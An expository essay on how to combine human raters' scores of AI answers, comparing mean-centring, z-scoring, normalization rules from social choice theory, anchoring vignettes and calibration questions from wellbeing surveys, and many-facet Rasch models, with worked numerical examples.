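The rule about dissatisfied raters adapts the head-count measure of poverty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes. It needs less information than the first two rules, since raters only have to agree on the threshold where satisfaction begins. Mean-centring removes this shared threshold by replacing it with each rater's own average. Every rater whose scores vary then has some answers below the threshold, even a rater who was pleased with all of them.

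A theorem gives some reason to focus on totals and the worst-off. Deschamps and Gevers proved it in 1978, as Blackorby and Bossert report, for groups of at least three people whose gains and levels are both comparable. They required the ranking to depend only on people's utilities, treat people alike, favour any change that benefits someone and harms no one, and ignore people whom the choice does not affect. They also ruled out always siding with the better-off. Apart from how to break ties between equal totals, only two rules meet these conditions: choosing the highest total, and a refinement of maximin that turns to the next-worst-off person when the worst-off are tied.

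Harsanyi favoured totals, or averages, which rank options identically when the number of people is fixed. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes the argument he gave in 1955. If someone had an equal chance of landing in the place of any member of society, the value of that gamble would be the average of everybody's utilities, so an impartial person would judge by the average. d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, record the standard complaints against totals and maximin. Totals ignore how utility is distributed, while under maximin the smallest gain for the worst-off can outweigh very large losses for everyone else.

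### Why mean-centring cannot change a total

Suppose that n raters each score every item. Write sᵢⱼ for rater j's score for item i and mⱼ for that rater's level. The total for item i is

Tᵢ = sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢₙ

After mean-centring, the total becomes

(sᵢ₁ − m₁) + (sᵢ₂ − m₂) + … + (sᵢₙ − mₙ) = Tᵢ − (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

The sum in brackets on the right contains no i, so it is the same number for every item. Comparing items X and Y, it cancels:

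(T_X − M) − (T_Y − M) = T_X − T_Y, where M = m₁ + … + mₙ

Centring each rater's scores does not change the ranking of the items by total score or the gaps between their totals. The proof does not depend on why raters' average scores differ, so for choosing the item with the highest total, it does not matter whether a low-scoring rater is harsh or dissatisfied.

The proof also works for any other constant subtracted from a rater's scores, but it requires complete data. If a rater scores item X but skips item Y, that rater's level is subtracted from X's total but not from Y's, so the subtractions no longer cancel.

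When every rater scores every option, mean-centring preserves the ranking of options by total or average score, but it can change their ranking by median. Suppose three raters give X scores of 70, 60 and 10, and give Y scores of 20, 65 and 15, in the same order. X has the higher median, 60 against 20. After mean-centring, X's scores are +25, −2.5 and −2.5, and Y's are −25, +2.5 and +2.5, so Y has the higher median. This matters for Balinski and Laraki's voting method, in which voters grade each option and the options are compared by median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some voters may be "tougher graders" than others, so an A from one need not be stronger praise than a B from another. If a tougher grader lowers every score by the same amount, this can change which option has the higher median but not which has the higher total.

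### Choosing for the worst-off rater

Two new raters, F and G, score answers X and Y:

| | X | Y | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F's score | 80 | 60 | X |
| G's score | 20 | 35 | Y |
| Total | 100 | 95 | X |
| Lowest score | 20 | 35 | Y |
| F's score, centred | +10 | −10 | X |
| G's score, centred | −7.5 | +7.5 | Y |
| Centred total | +2.5 | −2.5 | X |
| Lowest centred score | −7.5 | −10 | X |

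The total favours X by 5 points before and after centring, as the proof requires, but the better choice for the worst-off rater changes from Y to X. In the raw scores, G is worse off whichever answer wins, and Y is better for G. After centring, F, who gave Y 60, does worst under Y.

When a rater scores two answers, the centred scores are plus and minus half the gap between the original scores. Maximin on centred scores therefore protects whoever has most to lose from the choice, even if that person is content with either answer. That is a defensible aim, but it differs from helping someone who is dissatisfied with both.

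If G's 20 for X means what a 20 from F would mean, X serves G badly and Y is the right choice. If G is about as satisfied as F but marks harshly, X is right. Suppose G's scores understate G's satisfaction by c points on F's scale. X is then better for the worst-off only if 20 + c exceeds F's 60 for Y, so c has to be more than 40. Mean-centring sets c to 42.5, the whole gap between their mean scores. If even 3 of those points were genuine dissatisfaction, c would be 39.5 and centring would wrongly favour X over Y.

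Rules that give only some extra weight to the worse-off also require knowing which raters are less satisfied, so shifting one rater's scores can change the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes prioritarianism, which shrinks high utilities more than low ones before adding them, for example by taking square roots. On the raw scores, the square roots add up to 13.4 for X and 13.7 for Y, so Y wins even though X has the higher plain total. Raising both of G's scores by 42.5 makes X win by 16.9 to 16.5.

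### How dividing by the spread can reverse a total

Dividing by a rater's spread changes how much each of that rater's points counts, and the cancellation proof offers no protection. Three more raters, H, J and K, score the two answers:

| Rater | X | Y | X, z-scored | Y, z-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 80 | 78 | +1 | −1 |
| J | 70 | 68 | +1 | −1 |
| K | 10 | 60 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 160 | 206 | +1 | −1 |

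Y wins by 46 points on raw totals, but X wins on z-scores. With two answers, z-scoring reduces to a majority vote, so K's 50-point preference counts for as much as H's 2-point preference.

If K's points are worth as much as the others', Y is clearly the better choice on a total, because K gains 50 from it while H and J lose 2 each. X might have given K dangerous advice, while H and J saw only a difference in style. If K instead uses the whole slider to express a mild preference, X can be the better choice. H and J together lose 4 points, so X comes out ahead only if K's 50 points stand for less than 4 of theirs, which means K would have to stretch the scale more than 12.5 times as much as they do. Z-scoring applies a factor of 25. Over a longer list the factor would usually be smaller, because other answers would also affect each rater's spread.

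Replacing scores with percentiles also discards the relative sizes of the gaps between a rater's own scores. Adding up percentiles amounts to the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. d'Aspremont and Gevers criticize this method with an example in which three selfish people have an equal right to a cake, but every available division gives one of them less than a third and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The division that leaves the poorest person with the least always wins, because it gains a place in two people's rankings for every place it loses in the third's. They consider the Borda count a reasonable voting procedure but useless for judging whether an outcome is fair.

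Multiplying people's utilities together is one way to ignore stretching without dividing by the spread. Baccelli points to a neglected result that applies when utilities are positive and each person's scale has a real zero. Rules that multiply utilities can then meet three of Arrow's conditions in full and a weaker form of the one that rules out comparisons. The weaker form requires the ranking to stay the same when one person's utilities are all multiplied by the same positive number, but not under every change that preserves their order. The products here are 80 × 70 × 10 = 56,000 for X and 78 × 68 × 60 = 318,240 for Y. Halving K's scores would halve both products, so no amount of stretching by K could change the winner. But this assumes that K's scale has no unknown offset aⱼ, and we can't be sure of that with ratings.

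### Normalization as an equal say

So far the defence of normalization has been that it repairs a measurement. Another defence is that each person should have the same influence over a shared decision, which favours X even if K really does care more. In an election, for example, a voter who cares desperately and a voter who barely cares each get one vote.

Raw totals give more influence to people who use more of the scale, and they reward exaggeration. If H and J had known how the scores would be used, they could have given X 100 and Y 0, and X would have won by 210 to 60. Normalization removes the advantage of stretching every score, but a rater can still gain by pushing middling answers towards the ends of the scale.

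Relative utilitarianism turns this idea into a rule. Each person's worst option gets 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall in proportion:

normalized utility = (utility − lowest utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility)

The rule chooses the option with the highest total of normalized utilities. Dhillon and Mertens derived it from a set of axioms in 1999. Baccelli quotes their claim that it disproves the belief that satisfactory group decisions need interpersonal comparisons. He thinks this rule, like other normalized rules, still involves such a comparison, which is made by putting everyone's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1.

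The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, also wanted to give everyone an equal say, but they preferred to do it by giving everyone's scores the same variance. This is z-scoring without the centring, which doesn't affect how options rank by total score. They meant to compare moral theories as well as people, since someone torn between two theories has a similar problem of weighing one against the other.

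In practice, a single extreme score matters less under variance normalization than under a 0-to-1 range. Suppose a rater gives 50 to ten answers and 60 to ten others, then gives a 0 to one terrible answer. The gap between a 50 and a 60 falls from 1 to 0.17 under the 0-to-1 rule, about a sixth of its original size, and from 2 to 0.79 under variance normalization, about two fifths. Variance is the steadier basis for giving raters an equal say because it draws on all the scores, while the range draws on only two. Even so, an outlier considerably reduces the rater's influence over all the other answers.

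In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman considered the 0-to-1 rule, which scores each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, as a way to compare how fully people's preferences are satisfied. He found its results implausible as comparisons of how well off people are, because two people can each get the thing they most want while one has a far better life. Hausman took this as a reason to doubt that being well off consists in having one's preferences satisfied. The same objection applies to raters A and B. The rule gives B's 20 and A's 75 the same value, 1, because each is that rater's higher rating of the two answers. If all the answers to B's questions were poor, the best of them has not made B as well off as A.

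Defenders of normalization can reply that the 1 represents a share of influence and doesn't measure welfare. Equal votes, likewise, give people equal influence without implying that they are equally happy. This reply works when researchers use the scores to choose between answers, but not when anyone treats the normalized scores as a record of satisfaction.

Another reply is that researchers who know nothing about whose points are worth more have no reason to favour one rater over another, so equal spreads are a natural default. This argument has some force in K's case if only the scores are available. It has much less if K was asking about a drug dose and X got the dose wrong, because researchers then have reason to believe that K had more at stake.

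Giving every rater an equal say can also amplify small differences in the scores of raters who have weak preferences or none. After z-scoring, the translation rater who kept all 100 scores between 83 and 87 has the same variance as everyone else. People who favor an equal say should accept this if the small gaps reflect faint but real preferences, just as they accept the vote of someone who barely cares. But if the gaps are mostly noise, z-scoring gives that noise as much influence as another rater's preferences.

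Arrow, as d'Aspremont and Gevers report, had a different criticism of relative utilitarianism, which is that adding an option everyone considers worst can change which option ranks first. Suppose, for example, that H, J and K also score a third answer, W, and all give it 0.

| Method | Total for X | Total for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-to-1 range, without W | 2 | 1 | X |
| 0-to-1 range, with W | 2.17 | 2.95 | Y |
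| z-scores, without W | +1 | −1 | X |
| z-scores, with W | +0.96 | +2.75 | Y |

Nobody wants W, and nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. But W stretches the ranges of H's and J's scores, so normalizing shrinks their 2-point preferences for X to almost nothing, while K's preference for Y stays large. One could see this as an improvement, because W provides evidence that H and J find X and Y nearly equal. The drawback is that whoever chooses the other answers raters see can also decide which answer wins. Developers face a version of this choice when they decide how to combine raters' scores into the objective that a reward model learns.

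d’Aspremont and Gevers suggest that the criticism loses its force if the options always include the worst outcome each person can imagine, since nobody could then add a worse one. The nearest equivalent for ratings would be a fixed set of answers, from terrible to excellent, that every rater scores and that alone determines each rater's range or spread. This would stop the batch from influencing the result. Hausman's objection would remain, because the method would still treat the worst answer in the set as equally bad for every rater and the best as equally good.

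## Experiments that measure scale use with shared reference questions

Researchers cannot tell harsh marking from low satisfaction using ratings alone, so they need more information from raters. For example, they can have everyone score an extra item that is at the same level for all of them. If two raters score it differently, the difference must come from scale use or noise, and researchers can use it to correct the raters' other scores.

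### Correcting A and B

Suppose raters A and B, who scored the same two answers earlier, also score two reference items whose true levels are 30 and 70 out of 100.

| Rater | Reference item at 30 | Reference item at 70 | First answer, raw | First answer, corrected | Second answer, raw | Second answer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 75 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 5 | 25 |

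Two reference items are enough, leaving noise aside, because each rater's scale use has two unknowns, the offset aⱼ and the multiplier bⱼ. For B:

- multiplier: b = (50 − 10) / (70 − 30) = 1
- offset: a = 10 − 1 × 30 = −20
- corrected score for the first answer: (20 + 20) / 1 = 40

A's multiplier is also 1 and A's offset is +5, so A's 75 becomes 70. The gap between the raters on the first answer falls from 55 points to 30, because B marks 25 points lower than A for the same opinion. The remaining 30 points reflect B's lower opinion of the answer. Z-scoring would have removed the whole gap, while using the raw scores would have treated all 55 points as a genuine difference.

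The reference scores also rule out some explanations that fit B's ratings of the two answers. If B disliked both answers and used the scale as written, B would have given the reference items 30 and 70. If B liked both answers but scored everything 60 points too low, B would have given those items 0 and 10, since the scale stops at 0.

Reference items can also show that a rater stretches or compresses the scale. If B had given the reference items 10 and 30, the multiplier would be 0.5 and the offset −5. B's scores of 20 and 5 would then become 50 and 20, so a 15-point gap on B's scale would represent a 30-point difference in opinion.

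This assumes that B perceives the reference items to be at 30 and 70 and scores them by the same standard as the answers. Survey researchers have argued about both assumptions for more than twenty years.

### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of hypothetical people, in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Respondents rate their own health, for example, and then use the same scale to rate the health of the people in the vignettes. Because everyone reads the same vignettes, King and colleagues attribute differences in how respondents rate them to scale use.

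They offer two corrections. The simpler one replaces a person's self-rating with its position among that person's own vignette ratings. Someone who rates their own health 3 and two vignettes 2 and 4 falls between the vignettes, as does someone who rates their own health 4 and the same vignettes 3 and 5. The other is a statistical model they designed to make surveys cheaper to run.

Both corrections need two assumptions:

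- **Response consistency:** people rate the person in the vignette by the same standard as they rate themselves.
- **Vignette equivalence:** everyone understands the vignette to describe the same level, apart from random error.

Either assumption could fail. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* suggests that very conscientious people may hold their own health to a different standard than other people's, which would violate response consistency. People who have had the health problem in a vignette may also judge it differently from people who have not, which would violate vignette equivalence. The economist Angus Deaton objected that respondents may be unable to imagine a life very different from their own. He also pointed out that response consistency can be tested, because it implies that someone whose situation matches the one in a vignette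 should give themselves the same rating they give the person described.

*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions with World Health Organization data on people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. The data included self-ratings of mobility and cognition, vignette ratings, and objective measures of the same abilities. To test response consistency, the researchers compared the cut-off points people used for vignettes (such as where "mild" difficulty becomes "moderate") with those implied by their self-ratings and measured abilities. To test vignette equivalence, they checked whether different groups placed each vignette at the same level.

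Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, and age, sex and education drove the failures. Within single countries, vignette equivalence held in most of the African countries but failed in most of the Asian ones. These failures are a serious problem for any plan to use a few written examples to put an international pool of raters on a common scale.

Other researchers have tried to improve the vignettes. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* uses vignettes about fatigue, pain and enjoyment of life that do not name any disease, because earlier work found general descriptions less likely to break either assumption. In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried pictures instead of text, partly because written vignettes take respondents a long time.

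### Calibration questions about circles and lines

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked some reference questions that had nothing to do with the respondent's life. They define a calibration question as one that should have the same true answer for everyone. Their survey had 33 questions about wellbeing and 18 calibration questions, all on the same slider from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible").

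Nine of the calibration questions were visual. Respondents rated how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was and how large a region was on a map of an invented continent. The researchers avoided properties with a natural unit, such as the percentage of a circle that is shaded, and properties that people would see as good or bad. The other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information and freedom from crime. Each set of three questions had a low, a middle and a high item. None was extreme, so that respondents would have room on the slider to rate it higher or lower than others did.

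The respondents were in the United States and came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 5,970 who finished the survey, the main analysis used 3,358 who had answered the main demographic questions and passed quality checks.

People who gave higher numbers to the visual questions also tended to report higher wellbeing (the correlation between the two averages was 0.12). People whose visual ratings were more spread out also tended to have more spread-out wellbeing ratings (correlation 0.12). Both correlations are weak, but life satisfaction has no obvious bearing on how dark a person rates a circle. Benjamin and colleagues take the correlations as evidence of general scale use, meaning habits that people carry from one kind of question to another.

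The correlations were much stronger for the vignettes, at 0.39 for the averages and 0.46 for the spreads. This could be because people use the scale more similarly for vignettes and for their own lives. It could also be because people fill in the missing details of a vignette from their own lives, as the survey had told them to, so that happier people imagine happier situations. When a follow-up survey asked about other people's lives and dropped the instruction, the correlations were nearly identical, which suggests to the researchers that people fill in the gaps to a similar extent either way.

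### How much people differ in scale use

When Benjamin and colleagues plotted one group's average replies to the calibration questions against another group's, the points fell close to a straight line. They therefore described each person with two numbers, a shifter and a stretcher:

reply = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (common level − 60) + error

An item's common level is the average reply the whole sample would give to it. The shifter is how many points above or below average a person replies to an item whose common level is about 60, and the stretcher is how many points the person's reply rises for each point on the common scale. The stretcher corresponds to bⱼ and the shifter to aⱼ, except that the shifter is measured at 60 instead of 0. The researchers chose 60 because shifters and stretchers are uncorrelated there.

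People differed considerably in both their shifters and their stretchers. The shifters had a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The stretchers averaged 1, and 95% of them were between 0.4 and 1.6, so one person may report a difference of 4 points where another reports 16.

These figures give a rough idea of how much harshness is plausible. If raters of AI answers differed as much as these respondents, only about one random pair of raters in twenty would have shifters more than 22 points apart. A general habit of marking low would then be very unlikely to explain the 60-point gap between A's and B's levels. Raters may have stronger habits when scoring AI answers than when scoring circles, but those habits would have to be far stronger to explain the whole gap.

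General habits explain only part of how people use scales. To measure how much, the researchers gave 701 people 388 calibration questions on 60 topics and tested how well a person's scale use on one topic could be predicted from the other topics. After correction for noise, the other topics explained about three fifths of the variation. The figure rose to about three quarters among vignettes about people's own circumstances, either because people use the scale more consistently within that category or because the vignettes share a bias. A correction based only on circles and lines is therefore likely to leave some differences in scale use uncorrected.

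Scale use also changes over time. Among 2,472 people who answered the same 18 questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 89% of the variance in stretchers persisted, compared with only 55% for shifters. A rater's current harshness may therefore be a poor guide to their harshness two months later, so a project that collects ratings over several months would need to repeat its reference questions.

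On average, replies to the calibration questions were higher among married people and those who attended religious services more often, and lower among older people. Unemployed people used more of the scale on average. But all the demographic variables together explained only 7% of the variance in shifters and 14% of the variance in stretchers, so using one correction per demographic group would miss most of the differences between individuals.

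### Correcting group results instead of individual scores

The correction of A and B left out noise, which is large in practice. Even with 18 calibration questions, the standard error of a person's estimated stretcher was typically 0.27, almost as large as the true standard deviation of stretchers between people (0.29). With only two reference items 40 points apart, the noise Benjamin and colleagues estimate would raise the standard error to about 0.6. The correction also divides by the stretcher, so an estimate near zero produces an extreme score.

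Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise against correcting individual scores. They correct averages, variances and differences between groups, where much of the noise cancels out. To correct a comparison of married and unmarried people's life satisfaction, for example, they would:

1. Fit a straight line relating each person's calibration replies to the sample's average replies.
2. Use that line to predict what the person would answer if their life satisfaction were exactly average.
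3. Compare these predictions between married and unmarried people. Any gap is due to scale use, because everyone's satisfaction is the same by construction.
4. Subtract that gap from the gap in the raw answers.

The size of the correction depended on the question:

| Result | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, difference for married people | +9.7 | +8.9 |
| Life satisfaction, difference for unemployed people | −8.3 | −9.2 |
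| Freedom from anxiety, difference for married people | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| Freedom from anxiety, difference per step of religious attendance | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| Life satisfaction, variance between people | 662 | 274 |

The results for life satisfaction barely changed, while half of the association between religious attendance and freedom from anxiety disappeared. The researchers attribute this difference to where the answers fall on the scale. Life satisfaction averaged about 67, and demographic groups gave similar replies to calibration questions near that level. Freedom from anxiety averaged 54, and the groups' replies to calibration questions near that level differed more. If raters of AI answers behave similarly, harshness might distort scores for mediocre answers more than for good ones, or the reverse. A single offset per rater would not capture this.

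Correcting for scale use and noise removed more than half the variance in life satisfaction. About 41% of the raw variance was real difference in satisfaction as measured on the common scale, 12% was scale use and 47% was noise. Normalizing on the assumption that everyone is equally satisfied would have been a serious mistake here, because real differences accounted for over three times as much variance as scale use. These shares depend on the assumption that people answer wellbeing questions about as noisily as calibration questions. They also come from people with different lives, and raters who all score the same answers may have less to disagree about.

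To check that the correction helped, the researchers asked people how tall they were, both on the 0-to-100 slider and in feet and inches. With both measures in standard deviations, a perfect match would have a slope of 1. The correction raised the slope from 0.49 to 0.85 for height, and from 0.40 to 0.91 in a similar test with weight. This is good evidence that the corrected numbers reflect reality better, although some of the improvement probably comes from removing noise, because the correction divides by a standard deviation that leaves noise out.

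### The reviewers' criticisms and the newer data

In November 2025, The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two expert reviews of the paper in *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being*. Both reviewers were enthusiastic but had reservations.

Alberto Prati's main concern was the burden of adding calibration questions to a survey. The evidence came from many such questions, and he was unsure how well the method would work with the two or three that a large survey could realistically include. He suspects that this burden is one reason so few large surveys have adopted anchoring vignettes.

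Caspar Kaiser doubted that a single question could satisfy both main assumptions, because a question that better satisfies one tends to satisfy the other less well. People probably see the darkness of a circle in the same way, but they may not use the scale for circles as they use it for their lives. With a vignette about life satisfaction, they are more likely to use the scale as they do for their own lives, but less likely to imagine the same life as each other. Kaiser also wanted a comparison with the older statistical model for vignettes, tests in other countries and tests on people from traditional survey panels. He thought the most important finding was that the correction hardly changed the results for life satisfaction, which would be good news for wellbeing research if it held up.

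The finding in the paper's public version, which dates from December 2023, may not hold up. The researchers have since collected data from the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative panel of about 10,000 people, and they presented results at a workshop in March 2026, before releasing the revised paper. According to The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026), correcting with life-satisfaction vignettes raised the association between log income and life satisfaction from 3.65 to 5.93, an increase of about 60%. The difference for unemployed people grew from −5.83 to −7.21, while the difference for married people changed little.

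Two of the researchers said at the workshop that correction could change the estimated monetary value of avoiding unemployment by a factor of five. The coefficients above imply a much smaller change, since the ratio of the unemployment coefficient to the income coefficient falls by about a quarter, from 1.60 to 1.22.

The income result also illustrates Kaiser's point. The corrected figure is higher because people with higher incomes gave lower ratings to the same described lives. They may use the scale more strictly, in which case the correction is right. Or they may think they would be less satisfied with such a life, perhaps because it would be a step down for them. The correction would then treat a difference in opinion about the vignette as a difference in scale use.

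Daniel Benjamin said at the workshop that the revised paper shows many such violations are harmless. In particular, people can fill in a vignette's missing details from their own lives without invalidating the method, as long as they do not ignore the vignette altogether. Kaiser noted that nobody knows whether giving people cash or therapy changes how they use the scale. One could ask the same about raters who have spent months using better AI systems and may now expect more of a good answer.

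### Scales that bend

The correction assumes that a straight line converts one person's scores into another's. This can still hold when raters space the scale unevenly, as long as they all do so in the same way. For example, they might all treat the step from 80 to 90 as larger than the step from 40 to 50, and to the same degree.

Ratings are hard to compare when raters space the points on a scale differently. Kaiser and Lepinteur had found mildly uneven spacing for life satisfaction, and three other methods gave similar estimates. One of these compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height. They also found that individual differences in spacing were mostly unrelated to people's observable characteristics, so researchers cannot predict a rater's spacing from their age or education.

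Two reference items can't reveal a bend, since a straight line fits any two points. The risk is greatest for scores outside the range of a rater's reference scores. B gave the reference items 10 and 50, so correcting B's 5 to 25 means extending the line below B's lowest reference score. A third reference item near the bottom of the scale would help show whether that is safe.

### What could serve as a reference item for AI answers

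Kaiser's trade-off applies to AI answers too. B's opinion of AI systems is unlikely to affect how dark a circle looks, so a correction based on circles would preserve any dissatisfaction with the answers. But B might rate circles leniently and answers strictly, in which case the correction would misjudge how B uses the scale for answers.

A question about length would be closer to the task. Raters could use the same slider to rate how long an answer is, without judging whether it is too long. The number of words is the same for everyone, and length in itself is neither good nor bad. Researchers could also compare the ratings with actual word counts, much as Benjamin and colleagues compared slider ratings of height with feet and inches. The length question would still miss any habits specific to judging quality.

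Researchers could measure scale use with questions about factual accuracy. For example, they could write an answer that makes ten claims, three of them false, and ask raters how accurate it is. An expert might notice all three errors and a novice only one, so researchers who didn't account for this would mistake the expert's knowledge for harshness. Marking the errors for raters would reduce this problem. The errors should also be about equally serious, because raters may reasonably disagree about whether a wrong date is as bad as a wrong drug dose. Even a perfect set of accuracy questions would show only how raters score accuracy, and they may apply a different standard to helpfulness.

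Raters are much less likely to agree on how good an answer's tone, caution or political balance is. Some people find advice to see a doctor responsible, and others find it useless. If researchers use an answer with such advice as a reference item and set its score at 70, they have decided how much that caution is worth. A rater who dislikes the advice and gives the answer 30 would appear harsh, and the correction would raise that rater's scores for other answers as well.

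In the example of A and B, suppose that the two reference items are AI answers that researchers placed at 30 and 70, but that B, who reports opinions exactly, thinks they deserve 10 and 50. B's reference scores are the same as before, so the correction still raises B's score for the first answer from 20 to 40. If A agrees with the researchers' placements, the true gap between the raters is 50 points, and the correction reduces it to 30. It removes 20 points of genuine dissatisfaction because it assumes that the raters agree about the reference items, which is the kind of agreement it was supposed to test.

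This can happen even if no single reference item is controversial. If B finds nearly all AI answers worse than other raters do, B will also give lower scores to any AI answers in the reference set. The correction then removes that dissatisfaction along with B's harshness, just as mean-centring would. The shared items that Knowles and Lo recommend can therefore serve as a calibration set only if raters hold the same opinion of them.

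Researchers could try to hold the reader's needs constant with a vignette. For example, a traveller asks when the last train leaves, and the AI system gives a time that is an hour too late, leaving the traveller stranded. Raters could say how helpful the answer was to the traveller, whatever they would have wanted themselves. Most people would agree that it was very unhelpful, but this makes it a weak test of scale use, because a harsh rater and a lenient one might both give it 0, the lowest score. The most informative reference items are in the middle of the scale, where an answer has both merits and faults, and raters are more likely to disagree about how to weigh them.

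If raters repeatedly rank two reference items in opposite orders, the items do not have a shared level of the quality being judged. Kaiser (2026), in slides commenting on Benjamin and colleagues' method, suggests repeating the analysis with different sets of calibration questions to see whether the results change. Suppose B's offset is −20 on questions about circles, length and accuracy, but −45 on questions about tone. The extra 25 points may well be B's opinion of the tone, and researchers should not correct for them without further evidence. Matching offsets would be more reassuring, unless all the sets consist of AI answers. In that case they would be less so, because B's dissatisfaction with AI answers in general would lower the scores in every set.

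## Statistical models that treat low scores as rater severity

Researchers who have no calibration questions can try to correct for harsh raters by fitting a statistical model to the ratings. These models come from educational testing, where a pupil's mark should not depend on which examiner read the essay. They estimate each rater's severity, meaning how low that rater scores after allowing for the quality of the answers, and then remove its effect from the scores.

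Treating low scores as severity makes sense in an exam. The marking scheme defines a good essay, so an examiner who finds every essay disappointing isn't following it. But a rater's disappointment with AI answers may be what the developer needs to know about.

### The many-facet Rasch model

One of the most widely used of these models is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. Its facets are the things that affect a score, such as the answer, the criterion and the rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use this version for ratings of AI outputs:

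log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θᵢ − δₘ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

Pₖ is the probability that rater j gives answer i a score of k on criterion m. The left side is therefore the logarithm of the odds that the rater chooses k over the score just below it. Four numbers determine those odds:

- θᵢ is the quality of answer i.
- δₘ is the difficulty of criterion m, which is high if answers rarely score well on it.
- ρⱼ is the severity of rater j.
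- τⱼₖ is a threshold, meaning how reluctant rater j is to go from k − 1 up to k.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds are 0.5, so the rater picks the 4 over the 3 about 62% of the time. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are −0.5, which lowers that rate to about 38%.

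The thresholds describe how a rater spreads scores over the scale. If they are far apart, the rater gives the lowest score only to very bad answers and the highest only to very good ones, so most of that rater's scores are in the middle.

Raters have to score some of the same answers. Suppose two raters score one batch of answers and two others score another. Raising the quality of every answer in the second batch and the severity of both its raters by 1 leaves every θᵢ − ρⱼ unchanged, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the second pair of raters is harsh or the second batch is poor. If all four raters also score some shared answers, those scores can distinguish these two explanations.

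The Rasch model has an advantage over mean-centring, which raises the scores of anyone who got a bad batch. If rater B's batch was worse than rater A's, but both gave the same scores to the answers they shared, the Rasch model estimates about the same severity for each and does not raise B's low scores.

### What a severity estimate contains

The model has a single quality θᵢ for each answer, the same for all raters. The earlier model of a score also had a term dⱼ for rater j's general satisfaction. Adding it to the quality gives:

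(θᵢ + dⱼ) − δₘ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ = θᵢ − δₘ − (ρⱼ − dⱼ) − τⱼₖ

Harshness and satisfaction appear only as the difference ρⱼ − dⱼ, so researchers who estimate severity are estimating this difference. As with raw scores, a harsh rater and a dissatisfied one look the same, however many ratings they give. Overlap in the answers raters score does not help either, because it only rules out the possibility that the rater saw worse answers.

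### Correcting the ratings of OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare ways of training AI systems to summarize. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings cover 19 "systems", including two baselines (human-written summaries and the first three sentences of each article).

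The raters agreed only moderately. Among 371 summaries with ratings from at least two people, weighted kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones) ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish think the skewed scores lowered these figures, because most raters gave many 7s. Raters R04, R10 and R12 gave fewer. The model estimated that these three were severe on most systems and that R02, R06 and R08 were lenient.

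Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking. On raw averages, T5 ranked first among the AI systems, a system trained on human-written news summaries ranked second, and one that OpenAI trained on human feedback ranked third. After adjustment, the third system and a smaller one trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems looked good only because lenient raters scored them, and others looked weak because their raters were unusually harsh or kept to the middle of the scale.

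R10 scored severely and, for many of the systems, stayed near the middle of the scale. Severe raters, including R10, had scored the larger human-feedback system, so the model attributed part of that system's low scores to their severity and raised its estimate of the system's quality. A 5 from someone who rarely goes above 5 is better evidence of quality than a 5 from someone who usually gives 7s.

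That correction is sensible if R10 scores everything this way, but there are several reasons to doubt that the new ranking is based on such a habit.

Part of the change in ranking has nothing to do with raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a simpler model with no rater terms, and that model alone moved the larger human-feedback system from third place to second.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each system. Within any one fit, adding the same number to every quality and every severity leaves the predicted ratings unchanged, so researchers have to choose a zero, often by setting the average severity to 0. Each of the 19 fits therefore has its own zero, and the paper describes no step that aligns them. If the average severity is 0 in each fit, a system that happened to get only harsh raters would still look worse than it is, because their shared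 harshness would lower its quality estimate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a version that included the system as a facet, which would have put all 19 on one scale, but the data could not identify its parameters.

Separate fits also let a rater's severity differ from system to system, and the estimates did differ. Some of this is probably noise, because raters scored some systems only a few times. But a genuine preference would produce the same pattern. Suppose that rater L dislikes the style of system P and has no complaint about system Q:

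| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from other raters | 6 | 6 |
| L's score | 4 | 6 |
| L's score, corrected with one severity for both systems | 5 | 7 |
| L's score, corrected with a separate severity for each system | 6 | 6 |

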